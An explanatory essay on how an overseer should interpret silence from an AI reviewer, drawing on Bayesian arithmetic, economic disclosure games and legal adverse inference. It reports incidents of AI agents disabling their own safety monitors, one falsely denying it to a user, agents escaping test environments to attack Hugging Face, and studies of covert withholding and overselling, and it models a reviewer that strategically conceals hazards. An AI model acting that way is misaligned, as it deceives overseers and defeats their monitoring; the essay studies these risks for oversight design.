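# What an overseer may infer when a capable AI raises no warning

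## What a missing warning can mean

People increasingly use AI systems to warn them of problems. An AI system may review new software before a company uses it, monitor other AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human involvement), or report problems in its own work. On most days it raises no warning, and the person relying on it needs to know what they may conclude from that. Economists have long asked a similar question about sellers, such as what a buyer should assume when an advertisement for a used car leaves out the mileage. Much of the theory that helps interpret an AI system's silence comes from their answers.

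The running example here is software review at a company that runs an online shop. Human programmers and AI agents propose changes to the shop's code every day. An AI reviewer reads the changes, and the company expects it to comment on any that look dangerous. An engineer then decides whether each change goes live. She has time to read perhaps a tenth of the code, so for the rest she relies on the reviewer's comments or their absence. Real companies already work somewhat like this. OpenAI requires an automatic reviewer, Auto-Review, for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

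The engineer is the overseer, meaning the person, team or system that relies on an AI's warnings and decides whether work goes ahead. A warning is a message from the AI that a hazard is present, sent either unasked or in answer to a question. Silence means the overseer receives no warning, for whatever reason.

Under that definition, silence means only that the engineer sees no warning, whatever the reviewer did. If the reviewer writes ten alarmed comments and none reaches her, she still faces silence. A "looks good" comment also gives her no warning, but it adds a claim that may or may not be credible.

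### Five causes of silence

Suppose a proposed change modifies the code that pays refunds, and an hour later the engineer has seen no comment on the change. Any of five things may have happened.

1. There was no hazard: the refund change is harmless.
2. The AI did not look: the reviewer never opened the file that pays the refunds.
3. The AI looked and missed it: the reviewer read the file and failed to spot that the new code no longer checks who is asking for the money.
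4. The AI noticed and kept quiet: the reviewer worked out that strangers could now claim refunds, and posted nothing about it.
5. The AI warned and the warning did not arrive: the reviewer's comment went to a channel that nobody on the engineer's team reads.

To the engineer these are all the same event, an empty comment box. She can study the box for as long as she likes and it won't tell her which of the five produced it. Whatever separates them lies somewhere else, in the reviewer's logs, in the message system, or in the refund code itself, which she was hoping not to have to read. (How far the empty box should lower her estimate of the danger is a matter of probability, and a short formula gives the answer once she has the right rates to put into it.)

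The harmless change differs from the other four items on the list because it describes the code, while they describe what happened to a real hazard. A change can be harmless even if the reviewer skipped it. If one change in 200 is dangerous, a reviewer that never opens a file will still be right to post nothing 199 times out of 200. Months without warnings or incidents may therefore reflect a good reviewer, or safe code that was never reviewed.

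If the AI raised no warning because the code is safe, the overseer should let the change through, and extra checking wastes time. The other causes require the overseer to act, and the right action differs greatly from one cause to another.

If the reviewer never opened the file, the engineer needs to find out which files it did open and have it read the rest. Such gaps can be ordinary, and suppliers sometimes document them. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of technical documentation, describes a system that monitors AI agents for actions that go against what people intended. The system covers some customer requests but not those sent through the Chat Completions interface, which are still subject to other safety checks. A customer using that interface therefore learns nothing about the agent from the absence of a warning from this system. Gaps can also arise without anyone planning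 them. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has seen several cases in which one of its own agents, while still monitored itself, launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off.

A reviewer that read the file and missed the problem is harder to catch, because its log will look normal, showing that it opened the file, read it and found nothing. The engineer needs a better reviewer, a second one that makes different mistakes, or a person, because wider coverage won't fix this. Having the same reviewer reread the file may help a little, but it may just as easily miss the problem again. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that its monitoring "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity" and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

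Better detection does not help when a reviewer notices a hazard and keeps quiet. A more capable model in the same position would notice more and leave the engineer just as uninformed. Perhaps somebody instructed the reviewer to comment only on style, or to keep its comments few, and it applied the instruction too broadly. Or the reviewer may leave the hazard out because of what the engineer would do if she knew, which is called strategic omission and is much more worrying. In either case, the place to look is the reviewer's instructions and training.

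There is some evidence that models withhold information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), produced with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured covert actions, which it defined as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". Across a range of controlled tests, the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after training aimed at the behaviour. OpenAI cautioned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests may have confounded the results. Outside controlled tests, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling of success, which includes false or misleading claims and the concealment of ongoing errors, in 1.8% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public dataset of work with coding agents.

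The engineer wants to know how often a reviewer that has noticed a hazard fails to report it, and neither figure quite measures that. The 1.8% is a share of all sessions, and in many of those the agent may have had nothing to conceal. The share could be much higher among sessions where something had gone wrong and the agent knew it. Overselling also includes plain overconfidence, and counting those cases pushes the estimate up.

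When a warning is sent but doesn't arrive, the reviewer has done its job and the delivery system needs repair. An engineer who misreads this case and pays for a stronger model still won't receive the warnings. She would do better to send a test alert and check whether it arrives. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* instructs customers to subscribe to safety alerts if they want the alerts to reach a system that their own team operates. It also says that the monitoring runs alongside the agent's work without holding it up, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern. Someone who has to approve a change at three o'clock will have seen no warning if it arrives at ten past.

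### Two incidents at OpenAI

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI updated a public report on two incidents in its internal coding work. On October 3, while an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol was doing a job, a safety monitor kept recording findings but no human received an alert. On October 6, an agent running on another model, GPT-6 Astra, reported a job as complete without mentioning that it had removed the monitoring. When the user asked, the agent "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor", according to the OpenAI report, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

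In the October 3 incident at OpenAI, detection worked and the findings were stored, but the alerts did not arrive, so anyone waiting for one saw the same thing as on a day with nothing to find. With the stray comment in the running example, the message goes missing by accident, whereas at OpenAI an agent under observation had interfered with the alerts. An overseer who discovers a broken channel therefore has to ask who or what was able to break it.

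On October 6, Astra did not tell the user in its completion report that the new code left out the monitoring. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that the agent had recognised this, so a simple failure to notice can't explain the omission. Reuters quotes OpenAI as saying that in both incidents the agents "considered whether monitoring safeguards should be preserved" and then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

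The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI is still trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring in particular. "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior," the company said. To find one, it plans to build pairs of comparable tests, rerun the agents from the same point to see how they continue, and probe the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its output), according to Help Net Security.

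OpenAI built these models and could reconstruct what the agents did step by step, but it still can't say why they did it. The engineer in the online shop has much less to work with. So it seems wise to take "noticed and kept quiet" to mean only that the AI had the information and didn't pass it on. This leaves open whether the AI meant to deceive anybody, but an overseer can often act without knowing. If the refund code is open to strangers, the engineer needs to know that today, whatever the reviewer's reasons for not reporting it.

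Both incidents came to light on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News, so something other than the agents' own reports revealed them. However, Help Net Security reports that neither run stopped automatically and that neither incident received OpenAI's top severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team. One part of a company can evidently have a finding that hasn't reached the person who needs it, so it helps to specify who the overseer is.

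An earlier episode at the same company is a borderline case of a missing warning. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on June 27, and that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Failing to act on a warning is serious, but the warning isn't missing, and it is up to the people who received it to fix the failure. The signs that OpenAI missed are harder to classify. If an alert reaches one team but not the team that decides how to respond, the warning is missing for the deciding team even though the company received it.

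### Cheap talk and verifiable evidence

The user in the October 6 incident sensibly asked the agent, but the agent could answer "no" as easily as "yes", whatever it had done to the monitor.

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. In the online shop, a typical example is the comment "I went through this change carefully and it is safe." A reviewer can post that comment whether it spent an hour on the refund code, never opened the file, or found the hole and doesn't want to report it. The engineer can still learn something from the comment if she has good grounds, independent of the comment, for thinking that the reviewer is careful and wants what she wants.

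Verifiable evidence is a message that the overseer can check and that the sender could not have produced if the situation were different. Suppose the reviewer posts a refund request in a stranger's name, with instructions for running it on a test copy of the shop. The engineer runs it, and the new code pays the stranger. She doesn't have to trust the reviewer, because the request would have failed if the code were safe.

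An overseer can learn the same fact from an AI's statement or from evidence they can check. On October 6, the agent's denial worked as cheap talk as long as the user had only its answer to go on. Anyone who read the code could see that the monitoring was gone, but the false answer took away the user's reason to look.

A reviewer that has found a hazard can usually prove it, but an honest reviewer that has found nothing may have little to offer except its word, or at best a checkable record of where it searched. For example, one working attack proves that the refund code has a hole, but there is no comparably short proof that it has none, because that claim covers every request anybody might ever send. This is one reason people so often settle for silence as the signal that all is well.

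A disclosure game models a sender who knows something and chooses which verifiable evidence to show a receiver, who then acts on it. The sender can withhold evidence but not forge it, so the receiver must decide what to infer from any that is missing. Economists have used such games to argue that the receiver should infer the worst from silence, an argument known as unraveling. In the simplest version, the sender always has the information and the message always gets through, so silence is always deliberate. The engineer can't assume this of her reviewer's silence, because the reviewer may have missed the hole in the refund code or never opened the file.

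## How far silence should move an estimate of risk

Before the reviewer comments on a change, the engineer already has some idea of how dangerous such changes tend to be. Say she has checked past changes to the shop's payment code and found that one in ten contained a serious problem. (The share across all the shop's code might be nearer one in 200, but payment code is easier to get badly wrong than most.) So she starts at 10%. When the reviewer posts nothing, she revises that estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

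She needs four quantities. The first, r, is the probability of a hazard before any message, which she puts at 10%. The detection rate, d, is the probability that the reviewer notices an existing hazard, and the reporting rate, h, is the probability that it reports a hazard it has noticed. Their product, dh, is the flag rate, the probability that a hazard leads to a warning. The false alarm rate, f, is the probability of a warning when there is no hazard.

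The comment box can stay empty with a hazard or without one. The probability that a change is dangerous and draws no warning is r(1 − dh), and the probability that it is harmless and draws no warning is (1 − r)(1 − f). To get the probability of a hazard given silence, she divides the dangerous part by the total:

P(hazard | silence) = r(1 − dh) / [r(1 − dh) + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

Suppose the reviewer checks 1,000 changes to the payment code, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. It notices 90% of the dangerous changes (d = 0.9) and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones (f = 0.05). It therefore warns about 45 harmless changes and leaves the other 855 without a warning. It notices 90 of the dangerous changes, and the number that get no warning depends on how many of those 90 it reports.

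| Reporting rate (h) | Dangerous changes with no warning | Harmless changes with no warning | Probability of a hazard, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 55 | 855 | 6.0% |
| 0% | 100 | 855 | 10.5% |

If the reviewer reports every hazard it notices, silence greatly lowers the estimated risk. If it reports only half of them, silence still lowers the estimate, but the remaining risk is about five times as large. A reviewer that noticed more hazards would barely reduce that risk. Even if it noticed every hazard but still reported only half, the engineer's estimate after silence would be 5.5% instead of 6%.

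These estimates assume that the overseer receives every warning. If one comment in five goes to a channel nobody reads, silence from the fully reporting reviewer leaves her estimate of the risk at 3.1% rather than 1.2%.

### When silence is bad news

Silence can raise an estimate of risk as well as lower it. In one case in the table, it raises the engineer's estimate from 10% to 10.5%. Silence multiplies the odds of a hazard by (1 − dh)/(1 − f), which is the probability of silence with a hazard divided by the probability of silence without one. It therefore raises her estimate only if dh is below f, which means the reviewer is less likely to warn her about a dangerous change than about a harmless one.

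A reviewer that never reports hazards meets this condition as soon as it raises any false alarms, but the effect is tiny. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the odds go up by about a twentieth. If the reviewer never posts anything, f is also zero and her estimate stays at exactly 10%. Either way her estimate barely changes, and she should treat the change as unreviewed. The serious mistake would be to take this reviewer for one that reports everything, because she would then put the risk at 1.2% when it is about nine times that.

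Silence should greatly raise an overseer's estimate of risk only if the reviewer flags harmless changes much more often than dangerous ones. If it flags 60% of the harmless changes and none of the dangerous ones, silence raises the overseer's estimate of the risk from 10% to about 22%. This can happen without deceit, for example if the reviewer reacts mostly to untidy code and the dangerous changes happen to come from tidy programmers.

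### What a run of silences shows about the reviewer

So far we have assumed that the engineer knows the reporting rate. More realistically, she is unsure of it and wonders whether the silence itself is evidence about the rate.

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the reviewer conceals every hazard it finds and an 80% chance that it is honest. For simplicity, assume that an honest reviewer reports every hazard and raises no false alarms, and that r, the share of changes that are hazardous, is still 10%. An honest reviewer then stays silent on the 90% of changes that are harmless, while a concealing reviewer stays silent on every change. After one silence, the probability of concealment is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 22%.

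A single silence is not enough to justify accusing a reviewer, but the evidence accumulates. If the changes are independent of one another, an honest reviewer has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of raising no warning in fifty changes, while a concealing reviewer is certain to raise none. Concealment becomes the more likely explanation at the fourteenth silence, and by the fiftieth its probability has risen from 20% to about 98%.

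Each new silence also reassures her less about the change in front of her. The first lowers her estimate of the chance of a hazard in that change from 10% to 2.2%, because the reviewer is probably honest. The fifty-first lowers her estimate for a different change only from 10% to 9.8%.

The 98% figure depends heavily on the assumed hazard rate. If only one change in 200 is dangerous, an honest reviewer has a 78% chance of staying silent fifty times in a row, so that silence raises the probability of concealment from 20% to only 24%. Even modest doubt about the rate lowers the estimate. Suppose the engineer is 90% confident that one change in ten is dangerous and gives the remaining 10% to one in 200. After fifty silences, she should put the probability of concealment at about 75%. If she is evenly split between the two rates, she should put it at 39%.

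She has good reason for some doubt about her 10% figure, which came from old changes. The programmers may have become more careful since, perhaps because they know that a reviewer is reading their work. A long silence is evidence that they have. If she starts with 90% confidence in the higher rate, fifty silences raise the probability of the lower rate from 10% to about 31%.

Independence can fail too. Fifty small changes by one cautious programmer to one well-tested file are closer to a single observation than to fifty.

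The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the reviewer never opens the files. Suppose the engineer gives that a 10% chance, concealment 20% and honesty 70%. After fifty silences, the probability of concealment is 66% and the probability that the reviewer never looks is 33%. Concealment remains twice as likely as never looking however long the silence lasts, because both leave the comment box empty every time.

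### "I would have heard about it by now"

People often draw conclusions from silence without doing any arithmetic. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg titled a chapter after a common form of this reasoning, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He had also discussed it in his book *Relying on Others* as the "coverage reliability of one's community" (Gerken 2012, *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*). Whether the reasoning is sound depends largely on whether other people would have found out and passed the news on.

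*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists Goldberg's five conditions for inferring from silence. A source must exist (source-existence condition) and must cover the subject reliably (reliable coverage). Enough time must have passed for a report to come out (sufficient interval). The person must have heard nothing (silence) and must be someone whom a report would have reached (receptivity). Goldberg thinks meeting all five conditions is enough for a reliable belief, which counts as knowledge if it is also true.

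In the refund example, a programmer proposed the change an hour ago. A source exists if the company has switched the reviewer on for payment code. The interval is long enough if the reviewer usually finishes within an hour, but it would be too short if the engineer approved the change after two minutes. The silence condition holds once the engineer has checked the comment box and found it empty, but receptivity fails if the reviewer posts its comments somewhere else. Reliable coverage is harder to establish. It requires the reviewer to both notice this kind of hazard and report it, which amounts to a high flag rate.

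The formula also accounts for how likely the hazard was to begin with, which these conditions leave out. Suppose the refund change is a rushed rewrite with an even chance of being dangerous. The reviewer that reports everything it notices could meet all five conditions and raise no warning, and the engineer would still estimate the risk at 9.5%, nearly as high as her estimate for an ordinary payment change before any review.

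Pedersen and Kallestrup use Goldberg's account to defend the slogan that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. Their argument needs a source that, at least in a high proportion of cases, gives a person evidence of something if and only if it is true. Such a reviewer would comment on nearly all the dangerous changes and hardly any of the harmless ones. For someone interpreting silence, however, missed hazards matter much more than false alarms. If the fully reporting reviewer raised false alarms on half of all harmless changes instead of a twentieth, its silence would still lower the engineer's estimate of the risk to 2.2%. Halving its flag rate instead would leave her estimate at 6%.

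A reliable source can still mislead people who misjudge what it covers. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022), Goldberg describes telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades. The friend confidently denied it because he thought he would have heard. But the fall was real and had received relatively little news coverage. The engineer makes the same mistake if the company set up the reviewer to look for security holes and she concludes from three weeks without a warning that the shop is charging the right sales tax. The reviewer may be superb at security and still have a flag rate close to zero for tax errors, which is the rate she needs to know.

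Goldberg points out that people who rely on the absence of news about a subject their sources don't cover keep their earlier beliefs. Under the formula, silence from a reviewer that never reports likewise leaves the estimate almost unchanged, though the engineer may still feel that somebody has checked.

### Believing the worst and guarding against it

Logic textbooks have long listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. A standard example is that ghosts don't exist because nobody has proved that they do. Walton (1995) argued in *Arguments from Ignorance* that this kind of argument is respectable in some situations and fallacious in others. The respectable kind rests on "a presumption about what one would know if it were the case" (Walton, quoted in Hinton, 2018, *On Arguments from Ignorance*). One of Walton's examples is a thorough FBI investigation that finds no evidence against a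 suspect. The investigators would probably have found something if the suspect were guilty, so finding nothing counts in the suspect's favour. The engineer is in a similar position if a reviewer has read the whole refund change, tried to break it, and reports whatever it finds.

In Walton's other example, someone at a firing range who doesn't know that a gun is unloaded should assume that it is loaded. Hinton objects that this is a different kind of reasoning. Nobody can tell from a distance whether a gun is loaded, so it isn't true that one "would know" if it were. Sensible people also conclude only that the gun might be loaded, and keep it pointed away from everyone.

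Hinton seems right about this, and the difference matters a lot to an overseer. If the reviewer never opened the refund file, the engineer has no more reason than before to think the code is dangerous. At a 10% risk, it is still probably fine. She can still block its release without suspecting the reviewer or the programmer of anything.

How cautious the overseer should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that reading the change herself takes $200 of her time and always reveals a hazard if there is one, and that a hazard that goes live costs the shop $10,000. Reading is worth it whenever the probability of a hazard is above 2%. If the reviewer reports everything it notices, the probability after silence is 1.2%, so she lets the change through. If it reports only half of what it notices, the probability is 6%, and she should read the code even though she expects to find nothing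 wrong.

### Missing witnesses in court

Courts face a similar problem when a party could have called a witness and didn't. If a court counts the missing testimony against that party, it draws an "adverse inference". The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021) shows how much a court can require before drawing one.

Mr Efobi, a postman, applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 management and IT jobs at Royal Mail and claimed race discrimination. Royal Mail called as witnesses two managers who knew how its recruitment worked, but nobody who had rejected him. He argued that the employment tribunal should have inferred from the absence of those recruiters that the successful candidates were of a different race or ethnic origin, and that the recruiters knew his race when they turned him down. The UK Supreme Court dismissed his appeal.

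The court saw no need for special legal rules here and called the question "just a matter of ordinary rationality". A tribunal should consider whether the witness was available, what relevant evidence the witness could be expected to give, what other evidence there was on the point, and how much the point mattered to the case as a whole. Someone who wants the tribunal to draw an adverse inference must first state precisely what it is.

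Mr Efobi wanted the tribunal to infer from the recruiters' absence that they had known his race, but the facts didn't support him. Royal Mail received thousands of applications when it advertised jobs, and the tribunal had found no reason to believe that anyone processing his had looked at the birthplace he gave. The court also thought it unreasonable to expect an employer to call a witness just in case that person remembered something helpful to the other side. In terms of the formula, Royal Mail was about as likely to leave the recruiters out whether or not they had known his race, so their absence was hardly evidence that they had.

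The court's demand for a precise inference is also useful in the online shop. "The reviewer is silent, so something is wrong" could mean that the refund code is open to strangers, that the reviewer found the hole and kept quiet, or that it never opened the file. The engineer would need different evidence for each. The reviewer was available only if it ran on this change, and what evidence she could expect from it depends on what it read and what the company had told it to look for.

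An English judgment quoted in *Court drawing an adverse inference from the failure of a party*, a bulletin from the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, also requires that other evidence before the court justify the inference. Suppose the reviewer's log shows that it sent a refund request in a stranger's name, that the shop paid out, and that the reviewer then posted nothing. The engineer has good grounds for thinking that the reviewer noticed the hole and kept quiet, assuming that no comment was lost. Most of those grounds come from the log, and the empty comment box alone would have given her very little reason to think so.

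Withheld evidence calls for similar care, because people leave things out for good reasons as well as bad ones. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) describes how a judge or jury can handle facts that one side's argument leaves out, by building explicit explanations for the omission. These may include a suspicion that the prosecution is suppressing evidence to secure a conviction. The engineer can do the same when the reviewer's summary skips the refund file. If the company told the reviewer to comment only on style, it would have skipped the file whether or not there was a security hole, so the omission shouldn't change her estimate. If its instructions put payment security first, an innocent explanation is harder to find.

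The engineer has a weaker basis than a court for inferring guilt from silence. A court usually knows that the witness exists and that a party, often with a lawyer's advice, decided not to call them, but the engineer often can't tell whether her reviewer decided anything.

Courts can also count missing evidence against a party without deciding what an absent witness would have said. If Mr Efobi had first proved enough to suggest discrimination, the burden of proof would have moved to Royal Mail, and the UK Supreme Court accepted that the lack of evidence from the recruiters might then have made it hard for Royal Mail to meet that burden. The engineer can place the burden in a similar way, by holding back a payment change solely because nothing shows that the reviewer examined it.

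## The argument that silence reveals the worst

The engineer can apply Bayes' rule to an empty comment box only with some idea of how often the reviewer flags real hazards. Around 1980, several economists showed how a buyer could interpret a seller's silence without a comparable track record. The buyer has to know what the seller wants and what the seller could have proved. Under certain conditions, she can then conclude that a seller who shows her nothing has the worst product it could have.

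*A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) considers markets where buyers can't tell good from bad and pay a price based on average quality. Sellers of better-than-average goods do badly in such a market and may leave it. The paper finds that when sellers can get a certificate instead, certification "unravels from the top down". Once the best have certified, the average among the rest falls, and the next best have a reason to follow. *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Hart and Grossman, 1980) has a related result, which *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) generalises. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) turns the same argument into a game between a salesman and a buyer.

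### Five sellers and a box of apples

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) ran a very simple version of the game in a laboratory. A sender learns a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows it to a receiver or shows nothing. The sender can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is, while the sender earns more the higher it is.

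The number can represent the quality of a product. If no seller disclosed it, the buyer's best guess would be the average, 3. That guess is too low for the sellers at 4 and 5, so they disclose. That leaves sellers at 1, 2 and 3, whose average is 2, so the seller at 3 discloses too. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the seller at 2 discloses. Only the seller at 1 stays silent, because the buyer already guesses 1 and disclosing wouldn't help.

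These rounds can take place in the buyer's head instead of in the market. A buyer who can follow the reasoning guesses 1 the first time a seller shows her nothing, and a seller who expects this discloses anything better than 1. Grossman stresses that the buyer needs no experience with the seller. He assumes a single seller whom she deals with only once, since that seller has the most to gain by misleading her.

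The same argument applies to partial evidence. In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that could hold up to 100 apples and may print any true statement on it. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven". If there is no label, she should expect the box to be empty.

Milgrom's proof covers much more complicated cases. His salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may reveal or conceal each of them, but can't misreport any. Write x for the data, r(x) for the report he makes when he has that data, and θ for the product's quality. He could always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would:

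E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)]

The left side is the expected quality given all the salesman's data, and the right side is what the buyer expects after his report. A buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, so the two sides must have the same average over all the data he might have. If some reports left her too optimistic, others would have to leave her too pessimistic. But no salesman would make a report that left her too pessimistic. The two sides are therefore equal in every case, and the salesman conceals nothing that matters to her decision.

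Milgrom noticed that the game also has a less helpful solution, in which the buyer ignores every report, the salesman makes only empty ones, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. He dismissed this as unnatural, since a buyer who receives precise evidence will presumably use it. It is more plausible in the online shop, where an engineer with hundreds of changes to approve may never open the files attached to them. If the AI's behaviour has adapted to that, she can't infer anything from a missing file.

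### What the argument takes for granted

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) gives a short list of the conditions: disclosure costs nothing, the receiver knows that the sender is informed, and the receiver is sceptical about silence. A fuller list has six conditions.

1. The seller has the information, and the buyer knows this. A grocer who never counted the apples may leave the label off for that reason alone.
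2. The buyer can check the evidence. Grossman's examples include the number of oranges in a box and the weight of a diamond. A promise that a product will "make the buyer happy" doesn't qualify.
3. Showing the evidence costs the seller nothing.
4. The buyer knows what the seller wants, and it is always the same thing, namely a higher estimate of quality.
5. The buyer reasons correctly. On average, the receivers in Jin and colleagues' laboratory guessed too high when the sender showed them nothing.
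6. Every seller with a better product can prove that it is better.

An AI system could meet all six. Suppose an AI agent wrote the refund change, and that it wants its work to go live. (By "wants" I would mean only that its behaviour consistently favours that outcome, whatever goes on inside it.)

The company gives the agent a fixed set of attacks to run on a test copy of the shop, and the results add up to a safety score from 1 to 5. The agent must run the attacks but may choose whether to attach the results. The engineer can confirm the results by rerunning the attacks.

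An agent with a score of 4 gains by attaching it, and so does an agent with a 2, so if the engineer finds no score attached, she should assume a 1. She can conclude this without knowing the agent's past record or judging whether it is deceitful. But the worst here is only the lowest score on the scale. If a change that scores 1 is still fit to go live, a missing score is no reason to hold it back.

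### When a harmless change has nothing to show

The safety score works because it lets the agent prove good news. A reviewer that can only warn can prove nothing but bad news.

Suppose all the other conditions hold. The reviewer always knows whether a change is dangerous, and the engineer knows this. The reviewer can post a working attack without effort or penalty. It wants the change to go live, so it wants her to estimate the risk as low as possible, and she understands this. As before, one payment change in ten is dangerous.

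If the change is dangerous, posting the attack would raise the overseer's estimate of the danger to 100% and stop the work, so the reviewer posts nothing. If the change is harmless, the reviewer has nothing to post that the overseer could check. The reviewer is silent in both cases, so the overseer's estimate stays at 10%.

The overseer can't escape this by expecting the reviewer to be candid. If she expected it to post every attack it found, she would take an empty box as proof that a change was safe, so a reviewer with a hazard to hide would gain the most by leaving the box empty.

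Milgrom's proof fails here because it relies on the underrated seller being able to speak up. The engineer puts the risk of a harmless change at 10% when it is zero, and the reviewer has no evidence with which to correct her. A dangerous change can therefore go unreported among the harmless ones, and she puts its risk at 10% too, when the true figure is 100%. Over 1,000 changes, her estimates are 10 percentage points too high for 900 and 90 points too low for the other 100, so they are right on average.

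An engineer who had read about unraveling and assumed the worst from every empty box would be wrong nine times out of ten. A buyer's suspicion of silent sellers proves correct because sellers with good products respond to it by showing their evidence, which leaves the bad ones silent. A reviewer with a harmless change can't respond by showing evidence, however suspicious the engineer becomes.

Grossman considered sellers in the same difficulty, who can't prove their quality. If they have no other way to signal it, good and bad sellers all get the same price. His remedy was a warranty, which depends on something both sides can observe later. For example, a lawyer who can't prove his skill can still offer to charge $10,000 if he wins and $1,000 if he loses. But a warranty has to come from someone with something to lose. The reviewer in the online shop has no money of its own, so its supplier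 would have to provide the warranty.

### Adding a search record

Now suppose the reviewer can issue an all-clear, a positive statement that it looked for hazards and found none, and can support it with a search record. The record is checkable evidence of what the reviewer examined and found. Suppose also that the reviewer can produce a complete and clean record for 80% of harmless changes, but never for a dangerous one. The other 20% of harmless changes are too tangled to test properly.

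Of 1,000 payment changes, 900 are harmless and 100 are dangerous. The reviewer attaches a record to 720 of the harmless changes because doing so lowers the engineer's estimate of the danger to zero. The other 180 harmless changes and all 100 dangerous ones have an empty comment box, so the probability that a change with an empty box is dangerous is 100/280, or about 36%.

The box looks the same as it did when the estimate was 10%, but the estimate has changed because most harmless changes would now come with a record in the box. If the reviewer could supply a record for 95% of harmless changes, an empty box would mean a 69% risk. If it could do so for all of them, the risk would be 100%, which is the case of full unraveling.

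The worst case may remain unlikely even when good records are usually available. If records are available 80% of the time, an empty box multiplies the odds of a hazard by five. If only one change in 200 is dangerous, the risk rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%. This is still low, but it is just above the 2% at which it becomes worthwhile for the engineer to read the code herself.

Real records are less reliable than this one, because a reviewer that misses a hazard may produce a clean record in good faith. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* studies certificates that are sometimes wrong. It reports that De and Nabar argued in 1991 that such errors prevent good and bad sellers from separating fully, but it concludes that full separation is possible once the model includes the buyer's decision whether to buy.

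Suppose the reviewer notices 90% of hazards and can supply a clean record for 80% of harmless changes and 80% of the changes whose hazards it misses. Eight of the 100 dangerous changes now come with a clean record, so a change with a clean record has a 1.1% chance (8/728) of being dangerous. The meaning of an empty box depends on whether the reviewer conceals the hazards it notices. The table assumes no false alarms.

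| The engineer's view of the reviewer | Risk given an empty box, if no record is possible | Risk given an empty box, if 80% of harmless changes can have a record |
|---|---|---|
| It certainly reports every hazard it notices | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| There is a 20% chance that it conceals them all | 3.0% | 10% |
| It certainly conceals them all | 10% | 34% |

If the overseer fully trusts the reviewer, a missing record doesn't change her estimate of the risk. The reviewer would have warned her about any hazard it had noticed, so the record is probably missing because the code is hard to test. But if she thinks there is a 20% chance that the reviewer would conceal a hazard, the missing record more than triples her estimate, from 3% to 10%.

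A missing warning therefore means something different from a missing all-clear. How much a missing warning reassures the overseer still depends on the flag rate. A missing all-clear begins to justify believing the worst only when the reviewer could easily have supplied one for a harmless change and may have a reason to hide a dangerous one. If the company never gave the reviewer a test copy of the shop to search, no all-clear is missing, and the middle column applies again.

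### Proving some things but not others

Economists have studied many cases between a sender who can prove everything and one who can prove nothing. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé 2024) provides a useful test for these cases, which is whether the sender can "prove news better than the prior". The sender can do this if it has a message that would leave it better off than the receiver's starting estimate would, even when the receiver interprets the message as sceptically as possible. A reviewer that can show a search record passes this test, because even the worst reading of the record leaves the engineer's estimate well below 10%, while a reviewer that can only demonstrate hazards fails it.

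Escudé's own theorem concerns senders who choose what to find out. If a sender passes the test, the receiver learns whatever the sender found. If the sender fails it, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender finds out nothing and reveals nothing, and no other equilibrium is better for the sender.

A search record is also hard to trust if the reviewer can leave parts out. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes a 2003 model by Shin in which each piece of evidence is either good or bad, and the sender may show any selection. If the reviewer shows the engineer seven attacks that failed to get money out of the shop, she can't tell whether it tried only those seven or tried ten and left out the three that worked. Jiang explains that unraveling fails in such models because the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has, and the sender can't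 prove that there is no more.

Jiang gives the example of a hedge fund manager who shows investors the fund's recent returns and omits the early ones. The investors don't know when trading began, so any record they see, however long, may leave out earlier losses. Milgrom had already acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he suggested modelling a buyer who can't verify how much data the salesman has. For the engineer, a search record therefore supports an all-clear only if she can check that it is complete.

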